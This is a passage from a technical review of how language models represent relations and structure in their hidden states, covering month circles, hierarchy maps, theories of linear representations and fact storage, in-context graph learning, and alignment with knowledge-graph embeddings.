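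There is also evidence that the model uses the curve for dates. When Modell added vectors that trace it to the hidden states, the model's stated release years for songs, films and books moved towards the targeted year. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) had already found something similar for properties such as a person's year of birth. In a small subspace, the property's value keeps increasing along certain directions, and edits there can push the model's answer up or down. This relationship is weaker than strict linearity, because equal steps needn't correspond to equal numbers of years.

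Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, studied invented scenes rather than real places. They used synthetic sentences such as "The cup is above the table", built from 61 objects and six spatial relations. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model, linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly. They then averaged the states for each relation and tested whether adding the vectors for "above" and "left" gives the vector for "above and left". After they reduced the states to the few dimensions in which the relations differ most, the cosine between the sum and the actual vector averaged 0.99 for such diagonal pairs. In the full hidden state it averaged only 0.40, so the sum's direction accounts for about 16% of the actual vector's squared length.

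They also steered the model by adding a relation's vector, and concluded that the model uses this subspace. That conclusion applies to very simple sentences that state the relation outright, where a probe can succeed by detecting the word "above". Reading Lyon's latitude from its name is more impressive, because the latitude isn't in the prompt.

### Twelve months on a circle

A circle suits the calendar better than a line, which puts December and January at opposite ends. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that the hidden states for months and weekdays in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B lie in order around circles. They discovered the circles with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to express each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They grouped similar directions into clusters and saw the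 circles when they plotted the hidden states within some of those clusters.

To see what this means for relations, place the twelve months on a circle of radius 1, 30 degrees apart, with January at (1, 0). "Next month" is then a rotation by 30 degrees, and one matrix performs it for every month:

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.87 & -0.50 \\ 0.50 & 0.87 \end{pmatrix}$$

Addition needs a different vector each time.

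| Step | Start | End | Vector to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| January → February | (1, 0) | (0.87, 0.50) | (−0.13, 0.50) |
| April → May | (0, 1) | (−0.50, 0.87) | (−0.50, −0.13) |
| July → August | (−1, 0) | (−0.87, −0.50) | (0.13, −0.50) |
| October → November | (0, −1) | (0.50, −0.87) | (0.50, 0.13) |

All twelve vectors have length 0.52, and each points 30 degrees further round than the one before, so they add up to zero. The best single vector is therefore zero, as on the ten-hour clock, and it predicts that every month is followed by itself. In a real model, the circle is centred at some point $c$ away from the origin, so the rotation becomes $R(h - c) + c = Rh + (c - Rc)$, an affine map with constant $c - Rc$.

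Real vectors can come close to this pattern. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) computed word embeddings for the months from a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia. The median angle between neighbouring months was 31 degrees.

No single direction can replace the circle. The first coordinate is 0 for both April and October. A slightly tilted direction can give all twelve months different values, but it puts them in the wrong order, for example with December between February and March. Engels and colleagues give a more general criterion, calling a two-dimensional feature irreducible if no choice of axes splits it into two independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. On a circle, whatever the axes, knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, so the two can't be independent. The circle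 is still "linear" in the sense that it lies in a plane, and a linear probe with two outputs can read it.

Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circles, with questions such as "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 month questions correctly but only 29 of 49 weekday questions. They then moved the starting month's state to another month's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer about as much as swapping the whole state, which is good evidence that the model reads the starting month from the circle.

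A model can represent months in a circle without getting the answer by rotating around it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out which month comes six months after August by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. When they transplanted the part of the hidden state that encodes the sum in "6+8=" into a month question at layer 18, the model answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers month questions. The reverse transplant made it output 14, or sometimes 114, in an addition prompt. A circle for the answer month became reliably detectable at the final position only around layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

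The two sets of results are compatible, since a model can store the starting month on a circle and do the addition elsewhere. The matrix $R$ correctly describes how the months' vectors are related, but the model doesn't have to multiply by it.

### Comparing a circle with other shapes

Researchers who expect a circle can easily see one in a plot. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, instead make several shapes compete. (A manifold is a curve, surface or similar smooth shape.) Each hypothesis is a formula for the distance that two values should have. For a circle, with dates written as fractions of a year, the formula is

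$$d(y_i, y_j) = 2\sin\big(\pi \min(\delta,\, 1 - \delta)\big), \qquad \delta = |y_i - y_j|$$

Dates one month apart have $\delta = 1/12$ and a distance of 0.52, the same as the length of the steps in the worked example. For a line the distance is simply $\delta$, which makes 1 January and 31 December the furthest apart. The method then looks for the linear projection of the hidden states, usually to three dimensions, whose distances best match the formula, and scores the match on held-out examples:

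$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j}\big(\lVert Wx_i - Wx_j\rVert - d(y_i,y_j)\big)^2}{\sum_{i<j} d(y_i,y_j)^2}$$

A lower $S$ means a better fit. The prompts describe three people and ask a question, such as which of them took a bus first. Dates fitted a circle best in most of the models, and durations fitted a line with logarithmic spacing. On that line, the step from a day to a week is about as long as the step from a month to half a year. The durations in the data were spaced logarithmically, which may have favoured the logarithmic fit. Cities fitted a sphere better than a flat map in all three models tested.

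The best shape also depended on the question. When the prompt asked who was born in spring, the dates formed clusters instead of a circle at the end of the prompt. So the model doesn't represent dates as a circle at every layer and token position.

Tiblias and colleagues found that several shapes often score almost equally well, and they needed many repetitions to identify the best one. To test causation, they added random noise to the date's hidden state in the first layer. Noise within the subspace they had found lowered accuracy even when the subspace had only two dimensions, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This shows that the subspace holds information the model needs, but not that the model needs it arranged in a circle, because noise would also destroy a set of clusters.

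### Why months form a circle

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, ICML 2026) traces these shapes to how often words appear near one another. Its theory assumes translation symmetry, which means that how strongly two months are associated in text depends only on how far apart they are. January and February, for example, should be as strongly associated as November and December. The assumption is roughly true. In the sample used by Storan and colleagues, the average association at each distance accounts for 87% of the variation between pairs of months.

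The proof concerns word-embedding models such as word2vec, which learn one vector per word from these associations alone. Let $P_i$ be the frequency of word $i$, and $P_{ij}$ the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other. Earlier work had shown that such models approximately learn the leading eigenvectors of the matrix

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

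An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix only stretches or shrinks. If $M_{ij}$ equals some function $C(d)$ of the number of months $d$ between the two words, then a wave that goes round once a year is an eigenvector:

$$\sum_{j} M_{ij}\cos(30^\circ j) = \lambda \cos(30^\circ i), \qquad \lambda = \sum_{d=0}^{11} C(d)\cos(30^\circ d)$$

This works because the months $d$ steps before and after month $i$ have equal weight, and $\cos(30^\circ(i+d)) + \cos(30^\circ(i-d)) = 2\cos(30^\circ i)\cos(30^\circ d)$. The sine wave is also an eigenvector with the same $\lambda$. Each month therefore has coordinates $\cos(30^\circ i)$ and $\sin(30^\circ i)$ at equal scale, so the months lie on a circle.

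Waves with two or more cycles per year are eigenvectors too. If the association fades smoothly with distance, these waves have smaller $\lambda$ and add ripples to the circle. Historical years don't wrap around, so the same reasoning gives an open, rippled curve. For places, it gives slow waves across the map.

The theory also explains how a linear probe can read a date from a curve. A sum of enough waves approximates a straight line, so the probe can combine the wavy coordinates to estimate the date. Karkada and colleagues prove a bound on the probe's squared error that shrinks in proportion to $1/r$ for dates and $1/\sqrt{r}$ for maps, where $r$ is the number of coordinates the probe uses. Halving the bound therefore takes about twice as many coordinates for dates and four times as many for maps.

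Karkada and colleagues deleted every association between two months from the matrix, and the months still formed a circle. The circle doesn't depend on texts that list the months in order, because many other words are seasonal. "Ski", for instance, appears more with December than with August, and "beach" more with August than with December. Thousands of words help determine the eigenvectors, so changing 144 entries hardly affects them.

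For large language models, the evidence is the resemblance between the measured curves and the predicted ones. Karkada and colleagues did not prove anything about transformers, and they ran the deletion test only on word embeddings. Their theory gives each word one vector, but a language model's state for "May" depends on whether the sentence is about the month. When the prompt made clear that it was, the arrangement of the months' states became more circular from layer to layer, which the theory doesn't explain.

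Storan and colleagues extend the theory to other symmetries. In 371 Bach chorales, the associations between major and minor chords change little under transposition and inversion, and the predicted arrangement of the chords matched the measured one with an average cosine of 0.98. For stars and planets, the theory predicts waves on a sphere because of the sky's rotational symmetry, and the researchers found this pattern in the hidden states of five of the seven language models they examined. Their embeddings from four astronomy books matched the true sky much less closely, with an average cosine of 0.55.

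### From city to country to continent

Hierarchies are the closest of these structures to a knowledge graph, since each link from child to parent is a triple. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied five hierarchies, with chains such as Osaka, Japan, Eastern Asia, Asia. They built affine maps from averaged Jacobians, as Hernandez and colleagues had done, but used a separate map for each domain and level. Running a map backwards from a parent's state gives a direction such as "part of Japan" in the space of the children's states. The predicted parent is the one whose direction has the largest dot product with the child's state.

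They kept only links that the model got right in multiple-choice questions, and they tested the maps on held-out branches. For locations, they built the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. To test causality, they subtracted the old parent's direction from the child's state at every layer and added the new parent's. An edit counted as a success if the new parent became more probable than the old one, which is easier than making it the model's top token. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

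| Domain | Correct parent | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations | 93% | 57% |
| People | 89% | 65% |
| Organisms | 72% | 57% |
| Locations | 68% | 67% |
| Research topics | 52% | 35% |

One edit made a model place the Indian city of Silvassa in Japan, but another failed to make a model identify LeBron James as a tennis player. The gap between reading and editing was clearest in Qwen3 14B. On a set of examples that all four tested models answered correctly, its maps gave the right parent for 80% of organisms, but only 12% of the edits worked.

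The results were best when the inverted maps kept about 150 to 250 of the several thousand dimensions in each hidden state. Sakata and colleagues conclude that hierarchies occupy fairly small subspaces, but the range may reflect the method more than the hierarchies. Hernandez and colleagues kept 198 dimensions for the relation between musicians and their instruments, which is not a hierarchy, and 21 dimensions are enough to separate the 22 regions in the location data.

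Maps built for one domain still found many correct parents in another, but edits made with them there mostly failed. The subspaces that affect the output therefore seem to differ between domains. Sakata and colleagues also compared the shapes of the domains by measuring how their points cluster and enclose holes, without matching individual points. Most pairs of hierarchies were 0.3 to 2.5 apart, while hierarchies and ordinary nouns were about 4.3 apart. But the hierarchy points had passed through the inverted maps, while the noun points were raw hidden states, so this processing could account for some of the difference.

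The separate maps can contradict one another. For the Chinese city of Leping, they gave India as the country and Eastern Asia as the region, although India isn't in Eastern Asia. For dolphins, they gave the correct group, Cetacea, but placed that group among the fish. In a knowledge graph, following the links up from India could never lead to Eastern Asia. The maps recover many individual links, but they don't ensure the consistency a hierarchy requires.

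### What "locally linear" can mean on a curve

For a curved representation, "locally linear" can describe the curve itself or the model's computation near a point on the curve. The month circle illustrates the first meaning. The tangent to the circle at January has direction (0, 1). The table shows the error from following this tangent for the same length as the arc.

| Time after January | True distance moved | Error of the straight line | Error relative to distance |
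|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.017 | 0.00015 | 1% |
| One month | 0.52 | 0.14 | 26% |
| Three months | 1.41 | 1.15 | 81% |
| Six months | 2.00 | 3.72 | 186% |

One added vector can therefore represent "a day later" near the start of January, but not "a month later" throughout the year. This assumes that the positions between the months correspond to intermediate dates. If the model uses only twelve points, there is no short arc for a straight line to approximate.

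In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) seemed to show that the hidden states between those for individual days of the week are meaningful. They drew a smooth curve through the average states for the seven days at layer 28 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and moved the state along it. The output probability passed smoothly from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. When they moved the state along a straight line instead, the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day. This would be expected if the days lie on a circle, because a straight line between opposite points passes through the centre, which is equally far from every point on the circle.

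Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, argue that the smoothness comes from steering at such a late layer, where states translate almost directly into token scores. When they moved the weekday's state around the curve at layer 2 of the same model, the output hardly changed near each day and switched quickly between days. They also computed the Jacobian from layer 2 to layer 28 at points on and around the curve. Its overall size was smallest at the seven days, and the regions where it was small extended inwards and outwards from each day like the spokes of a wheel.

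Gupta and colleagues then looked for anything that might fill the gaps between days on the circle. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" shifts the state towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta and colleagues reproduced such shifts, but they were at most 6.3 degrees for clock times, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the state halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. Uncertainty between two days didn't fill the gaps either, because in sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the state stayed in the direction of one day and moved towards the circle's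 centre.

Weekdays are a favourable case for this argument because English has no words for anything between Monday and Tuesday, and Gupta and colleagues did not test continuous quantities such as colour. They also found that scores for the weekday tokens explain much, but not all, of the sensitivity pattern. Their results still show that a smooth curve through a few averages is not evidence of a continuous representation.

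They also separate the two meanings of "locally linear". Near Monday, the model's computation may be very close to linear, with a small Jacobian that correctly predicts that small changes have little effect but fails to predict the switch to Tuesday. If countries and athletes behave like weekdays, this would help explain why GPT-J's averaged Jacobians were too small, which Hernandez and colleagues corrected with $\beta$. Measuring the size of the Jacobian along the line from one country's hidden state to another's would test this.

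## Why does training produce linear and graph-like structure?

A language model's training objective measures only how much probability the model gives to the token that comes next, and has no term for circles, maps or linear relations. Karkada and colleagues traced some shapes to symmetries in how often words occur together, but their proof covers only word embeddings. Other theories start from the prediction task and explain different parts of the structure.

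### Concepts with two values

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) assumes that every token corresponds to a list of yes-or-no concepts, such as whether it is royal and whether it is male. A context settles some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" shows that the next word is royal but leaves the gender open, so the model has to divide its probability between "king" and "queen". Every combination of concepts has its own token, so "king" and "queen" differ only in gender.

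In this theory, gender is linear if switching it always moves a token's unembedding vector in the same direction, so that $g(\text{king}) - g(\text{queen})$ is parallel to $g(\text{man}) - g(\text{woman})$. The softmax formula connects these differences to probabilities:

$$\log\frac{p(\text{king}\mid x)}{p(\text{queen}\mid x)} = h(x)\cdot\big(g(\text{king}) - g(\text{queen})\big)$$

Suppose the odds of male to female are the same for both pairs of words in every context that leaves gender open. Then the two differences have the same dot product with the hidden state of every such context, so they can differ only in directions orthogonal to all those states. The assumption holds if gender is statistically independent of all other concepts. It isn't independent in real text, since "The nurse is a" and "The ruler of a kingdom is a" suggest different odds.

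Jiang and colleagues therefore look at contexts that do settle the gender, where one of the two words should have a probability of zero. Softmax can only approach zero, by making a dot product larger and larger. Let $\Delta = g(\text{king}) - g(\text{queen})$, and let $h_m$ and $h_f$ be the hidden states for contexts that settle the gender as male and as female. The simplified loss is

$$e^{-\Delta\cdot h_m} + e^{\Delta\cdot h_f}$$

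Each step of gradient descent adds a positive multiple of $h_m$ to $\Delta$ and subtracts a positive multiple of $h_f$. It does the same to "man" minus "woman". The two differences become parallel in the limit, whatever their initial directions.

For example, let $h_m = (1, 0)$ and $h_f = (-1, 0)$, and let the two differences start at (0, 1) and (0, −1), so they point in opposite directions. Training changes only the first coordinate. When it reaches 3, the differences are (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8, and when it reaches 10 the cosine is 0.98. But the gradient shrinks exponentially as the coordinate grows, so getting from 0 to 10 takes over a thousand times as long as getting from 0 to 3. After a realistic amount of training, the differences can therefore be less parallel than a theorem about the limit implies.

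The proof also keeps the hidden states fixed and covers only contexts that determine a single concept. A second theorem lets both the hidden states and the unembedding vectors change, provided they start at right angles and with equal lengths. Simulations without these restrictions, using three to seven concepts with random dependencies between them, still gave average cosine similarities of at least 0.97 between the unembedding differences for a concept.

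The theory predicts that a concept has the same direction in the hidden states as in the unembedding. Jiang and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B's hidden states for French and Spanish versions of the same sentences. The difference between them was most similar to the unembedding differences for pairs of languages, as predicted, although the cosine similarities were much lower than in the simulations.

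This is a reasonable explanation of why offsets and simple probes work for concepts with two values, but it doesn't explain why one matrix should map every country to its capital.

### Linear in every equivalent model or in none

A model's probabilities don't determine its vectors, so even a perfectly linear relation could be an artifact of the coordinates. For any invertible matrix $M$, replacing every final hidden state $h$ with $Mh$ and every unembedding vector $g$ with $(M^{-1})^\top g$ leaves every dot product $h^\top g$ unchanged, and therefore every probability.

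An affine relation survives this change. Let $h(s)$ be the final-layer state after a text $s$, such as "France", and let $h(sq)$ be the state after the same text followed by a question $q$. If $h(sq) = A\,h(s) + a$, then the new states $\tilde h = Mh$ satisfy

$$\tilde h(sq) = MAM^{-1}\,\tilde h(s) + Ma$$

The matrix is different, but the relation is still affine.

Models with identical probabilities can differ in other ways too. Suppose hidden states have two coordinates and the unembedding uses only the first. The table shows two such models on three texts whose states $h(s)$ all have the same first coordinate.

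| Text | Second coordinate of $h(s)$, model A | Second coordinate of $h(s)$, model B | First coordinate of $h(sq)$, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 4 |

In model A, doubling the second coordinate gives the answer. Model B stores the cube of that coordinate instead, so no affine map fits all three rows. After any text, each token has the same probability in model A as in model B, because no score depends on the second coordinate.

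*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) shows that two models give the same probabilities for all texts if and only if an invertible matrix relates their vectors, once we discard the parts that never affect a token's score. The models can have different widths. An affine relation therefore holds in all models with the same probabilities or in none of them, provided that the part of the output state that the map predicts and the part of $h(s)$ that it uses both affect token scores. The example violates the condition on $h(s)$.

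When the theorem's conditions hold, changing the model's vectors without changing its predictions can't make a linear relation nonlinear or a nonlinear one linear. Whether "capital of" is linear therefore depends only on the probabilities the model predicts. But the theorem doesn't identify which relations are linear, and it would still hold if none were.

The theorem also applies to real models only loosely. Two trained models never give exactly the same probabilities, and the theorem doesn't cover near matches. It also concerns only final-layer states, while Hernandez and colleagues' maps start from a middle layer, where a model could scramble its states and unscramble them later without changing its output. Ideally, such a theorem would explain why their maps did well on similar relations in GPT-J, GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B, but this one doesn't imply that result.

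In one respect, real models are more regular than the theory requires. Marconato and colleagues show that two unembedding differences are parallel, in the part that affects scores, exactly when the log-odds of the two pairs are proportional in every context:

$$\log\frac{p(\text{king}\mid x)}{p(\text{queen}\mid x)} = \beta\,\log\frac{p(\text{man}\mid x)}{p(\text{woman}\mid x)}$$

This allows the odds to vary between contexts, so it is much weaker than the constant odds in Jiang and colleagues' first argument. Outside that part, the differences could point in any direction. Yet researchers often see parallel differences when they plot the whole vectors, and large distortions in the unused directions would hide this pattern. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the training algorithm or the architecture favours some of the equivalent models over others. Gradient descent's bias towards parallel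 differences could be one reason.

### Facts stored in the subject's vector

Ravfogel and colleagues offer a theory of relations between entities. They consider $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, where each relation randomly pairs every subject with a different one of $N$ possible answers. Because the pairing is random, a model can't guess any fact from the others and has to memorize all $NR$ of them. Their Theorem 4.1 states that a one-layer transformer can do this with vectors of dimension

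$$d = 6R\log_2 N + 1$$

The theorem is stated with "log" and no base, but the lemma used to prove it has base 2. With 4,096 subjects and 8 relations, $\log_2 N$ is 12, so $d = 6 \times 8 \times 12 + 1 = 577$.

The proof constructs the model explicitly. Each answer gets a code of $6\log_2 N = 72$ numbers, each +1 or −1. The lemma guarantees 4,096 such codes, with a dot product of at most 54 between any two different codes. A code's dot product with itself is 72, so the right answer gets the highest score. A subject's vector contains the codes of its eight answers, one after another, followed by a zero. The vector for relation $j$ is zero everywhere except in the last place, which is $j$.

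Attention adds the two vectors together, and the feed-forward network then has to pick out block $j$. For every number $v$ in block $\ell$, it computes

$$\max\big(0,\; v - 2|j-\ell|\big) - \max\big(0,\; -v - 2|j-\ell|\big)$$

In block $j$, the term $2|j-\ell|$ is zero and the result is $v$. In every other block, the term is at least 2, so both maxima are zero. Adding up the blocks leaves only the code for the requested answer.

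Every relation in this construction is exactly linear, because a matrix that copies out one block of the subject's vector recovers the answer. The blocks can also share coordinates. The subject's vector is then a sum of attribute vectors, each transformed by its relation's own matrix, and the relations stay linear as long as another matrix can separate the attributes.

In the usual theory of memorization, a subject's vector is a random label, and the attention or feed-forward weights store the facts like entries in a lookup table. The number of these weights has to grow in proportion to $NR$. The construction above stores the facts in the table of embeddings instead, and the width of its feed-forward network grows only with $R\log N$. This doesn't compress the facts, since 4,096 subject vectors of 577 numbers each still take about 2.4 million numbers. Ravfogel and colleagues note that the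 total is similar for both methods.

Gradient descent found solutions that use fewer dimensions than the proof requires. For 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, the formula gives 1,153 dimensions, but the trained models described earlier needed 128. Models with frozen random embeddings, which have to use the lookup method, needed 512. When Ravfogel and colleagues varied the number of subjects, $N$, the smallest sufficient dimension grew with the logarithm of $N$ for trainable embeddings and as a power of $N$ for frozen ones.

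To test whether the network had learned to select facts or had stored them, they froze a trained model and drew a new set of random facts. For each relation, they had already fitted a matrix that read the old answers from the subjects' vectors. They calculated new subject vectors from which the same matrices would read the new answers, and put these into the model. Without further training, the frozen network achieved substantial accuracy on the new facts. A lookup table of the old facts would have failed, as did the models trained with random embeddings, which scored near chance.

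The theory also predicts which mistakes a model makes when its vectors have too few dimensions to keep the attributes apart. With 48 dimensions and 16 relations, a model answered 59% of the questions correctly. In 84% of its errors, it gave the right subject's answer for a different relation, like answering a question about Miles Davis's instrument with his home town. If errors were random, 0.37% would be of this kind. For a model with frozen embeddings and similar accuracy, the figure was 39%.

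The only evidence so far for pretrained models is the correlational probing described earlier. Most entity names in these models span several tokens, so the sum of attributes would have to form in the middle layers, through subject enrichment.

### The cost of following several relations

Answering "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" requires following two relations in a row. With $R$ relations, there are $R^k$ possible $k$-step questions about each subject. For 8 relations and 4 steps, that is 4,096 questions, and storing a 72-number code for each answer would take about 295,000 numbers per subject. Ravfogel and colleagues compare three ways to answer these questions.

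| Method | Layers | Dimension grows with | Feed-forward width grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up one fact per layer | $k$ | $k + \log N + \log R$ | $NR$ |
| Store all $k$-step answers in the subject's vector | $k$ | $R^k\log N + k$ | $R^k\log N$ |
| Write out each intermediate answer | 1 | $R\log N + k$ | $R\log N$ |

When a model writes out the intermediate answer, that answer becomes an input token with its own vector, which contains the facts about that entity. The model can use this vector to chain relations, which affine maps alone can't do.

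Ravfogel and colleagues prove a lower bound showing that models that don't write out their steps need either many dimensions or many weights, although the bound leaves a gap for vectors of intermediate size. In experiments with 2,048 subjects and 256 dimensions, one-layer models that wrote out their steps were almost perfect, even with four steps and 16 relations. Without written steps, accuracy fell sharply as the number of steps and relations grew. Part of that drop may be because the models had only one layer, since the constructions without written steps use $k$ layers.

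### Learning a map from single edges

Unlike the random facts above, which are independent of one another, the edges of a graph together determine how far apart any two nodes are. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to memorize the edges of a graph in which many separate paths of equal length lead away from one root. Training included every edge individually, in both directions. For 75% of the paths, the models also learned to output the first node after the root when given the node at the far end. They were then tested on the same task for the remaining paths.

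A model that stored the edges in a lookup table would have to trace the path back one edge at a time within a single pass. Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that learning this computation should become exponentially harder as the path gets longer, because training doesn't reward partly correct computations. Yet the models succeeded on paths of 6 to 10 steps and graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, in some cases with 100% accuracy. Models with the Mamba architecture, which doesn't use attention, also succeeded.

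The token embeddings show how this is possible. Nodes on the same path had similar vectors, even on test paths whose ends had never appeared in the same training example. The model can therefore pick the root's neighbour whose vector best matches that of the far end. This takes one step, however long the path is. The same clusters formed in models trained only on the edges.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe two ways to score a possible edge between nodes $u$ and $v$, where $\Phi$ gives each node's vector:

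$$\text{lookup: } \Phi(u)^\top W\,\Phi(v) \qquad\qquad \text{geometric: } \Phi(u)\cdot\Phi(v)$$

A lookup uses arbitrary vectors as node labels and stores the edges in $W$, whereas the geometric version requires connected nodes to have similar vectors.

A ring of twelve nodes shows how edges can produce long-range structure. Suppose a walker stays put or moves to one of the two neighbouring nodes at each step, and let $K$ be the matrix that counts these moves. As with the months, waves around the ring are eigenvectors of $K$, and a wave with $m$ cycles has eigenvalue $1 + 2\cos(30^\circ m)$.

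| Cycles around the ring | Eigenvalue for one step | For six steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.73 | 416 |
| 2 | 2 | 64 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

The slowest waves, which also arrange the months in a circle, contribute most to the count of long walks. A model that keeps these waves and drops the faster ones therefore gains information about distance that no single edge contains.

In very simple models, with only an embedding and an unembedding that share their weights, Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that training on single edges did this even when the vectors had room for every wave. They have only a partial explanation of why. For deeper models the puzzle is harder, because a lookup table is also available, and several obvious explanations fail:

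- The questions about paths can't be the cause, because training on edges alone produces the same geometry.
- The models have room for a lookup table, since on small graphs the same set-up fitted the edges with frozen random vectors.
- The lookup table is easier to find. On small graphs it took 2 training steps, while the geometry took about 100.
- For graphs with few edges per node, the geometric version isn't much more compact. The lookup table is at most about twice as complex.

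The vectors in transformers were also less neatly arranged than those in the simple models, possibly because transformers mix the two kinds of storage. The edges in these graphs have no labels, so the result explains how vectors can come to reflect closeness in a graph, but not how a model would distinguish "capital of" from "borders".

### A graph learned from the prompt

When the same kind of graph is in the prompt instead of the weights, models trained on next-token prediction fail at the path task even for tiny graphs. But hidden states can still come to resemble a graph that appears only in the prompt. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a square grid, took a random walk along it, and gave Llama-3.1-8B the resulting sequence of words. After enough words, the words' average hidden states at layer 26 formed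 a recognizable grid when plotted along their two main directions of variation.

To measure the change, they used the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between the states of neighbouring words:

$$E = \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{edges}} \lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2$$

The energy fell as the prompt grew and reached its minimum shortly before the model became good at predicting a valid next word. Park and colleagues prove that if states minimize the energy without collapsing to a single point, such a plot will show the patterns that vary most slowly across the graph. For a ring, these are the waves that complete one cycle around it.

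The model retained familiar meanings. When the researchers arranged the weekdays around a ring in a shuffled order, the usual circle of days still occupied the two main directions of variation, and the new ring appeared in the next two. With enough context, the model followed the new order.

It is less clear whether the model uses the grid. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* points out that a much simpler rule solves the task: if B followed A earlier in the prompt, predict B when A appears again. Consecutive words in a walk are always neighbours, so this rule always gives a valid step. Attention heads that implement it are common in language models, and disabling them substantially lowered performance, according to the conference abstract.

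The grid could also be a side effect of mixing neighbouring words. Suppose each node's vector on the ring of twelve nodes is repeatedly replaced by the average of itself and its two neighbours. One round shrinks the one-cycle wave to 91% of its size, the two-cycle wave to 67% and the three-cycle wave to 33%. After six rounds, the waves are at 57%, 9% and 0.1% of their original sizes. Even random vectors would therefore start to form a circle, without any component of the network representing the whole ring. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) gives a similar but more detailed theory, in which a bias towards slow patterns makes the states converge both as the prompt grows and from layer to layer.

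Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, found evidence that models do more than copy. When they gave a model walks that mixed two graphs, its hidden states represented both at once, in orthogonal subspaces. Transplanting late-layer states from one prompt to another almost completely transferred the preference for one graph. Adding a vector for the difference between the graphs also shifted the predictions as intended, while control vectors of the same length didn't. They conclude that the copying rule and some inference about the graph's structure operate in parallel.

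Even so, models have trouble using the structure for anything else. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B. The models continued a walk well when they could do so immediately, but much worse when the walk was in the user's message and the next word had to come in the reply, only a few formatting tokens later. The hidden states reflected the graph equally well in both cases. We would expect these results if immediate continuation relies mostly on copying.

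A harder test followed the walk with examples of a rule, such as going from each word to the word two cells below it. On a perfect grid of hidden states, this rule is a single added vector, like a relation in TransE. The models reached only about 40% on the easiest grids. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75%, so the rule wasn't the main obstacle. Lepori and colleagues also found that the words' hidden states reflected the grid less well in the examples than in the walk.

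Reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Newer models may do better. In the open models, at least, hidden states can have the geometry of a graph even when the model cannot follow a simple relation on it.

### Prediction and geometric penalties

In all these cases, the structure arose as the models learned to predict tokens. No loss depended directly on distances between hidden states, whereas TransE's loss penalizes distances directly.

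A pattern that accompanies good predictions isn't necessarily a good training target. The Dirichlet energy falls as Llama reads a walk, but a model trained only to minimize it could give every word the same hidden state. A TransE penalty for "located in" would pull the hidden states for Paris and Lyon together, but the model has to distinguish the two cities to predict text about them.

A model could also satisfy a penalty without using the structure. The all-or-none theorem allows arbitrary changes to final-layer states in directions that don't affect token scores. If a penalty applies to the whole state, training could encode a perfect copy of a knowledge graph in those directions and leave every prediction unchanged.

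## How closely do hidden states match separately trained knowledge-graph embeddings?

TransE and a language model both produce a vector for France, but the coordinates of the two vectors don't correspond and may differ in number, so researchers can only compare how the two methods arrange many entities relative to one another. The matches they have found are well above chance, but most show only that similar entities are near each other in both spaces, which is much weaker than showing that both spaces represent relations the same way.

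### Fitting a map and testing it on new entities

The usual method, called space alignment, is to fit a map from one space to the other. Let the rows of $X$ be the hidden states of some entities and the rows of $Y$ their graph vectors. The Procrustes method finds the orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation with or without a reflection, that brings the rows closest together:

$$W = \arg\min_{W^\top W = I} \lVert XW - Y\rVert^2 = UV^\top, \qquad \text{where } X^\top Y = U\Sigma V^\top$$

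The last expression is the singular value decomposition of $X^\top Y$. An orthogonal map preserves all lengths and angles, so it fits well only if the two arrangements already have nearly the same shape. An unrestricted linear map can also stretch and shear the space.

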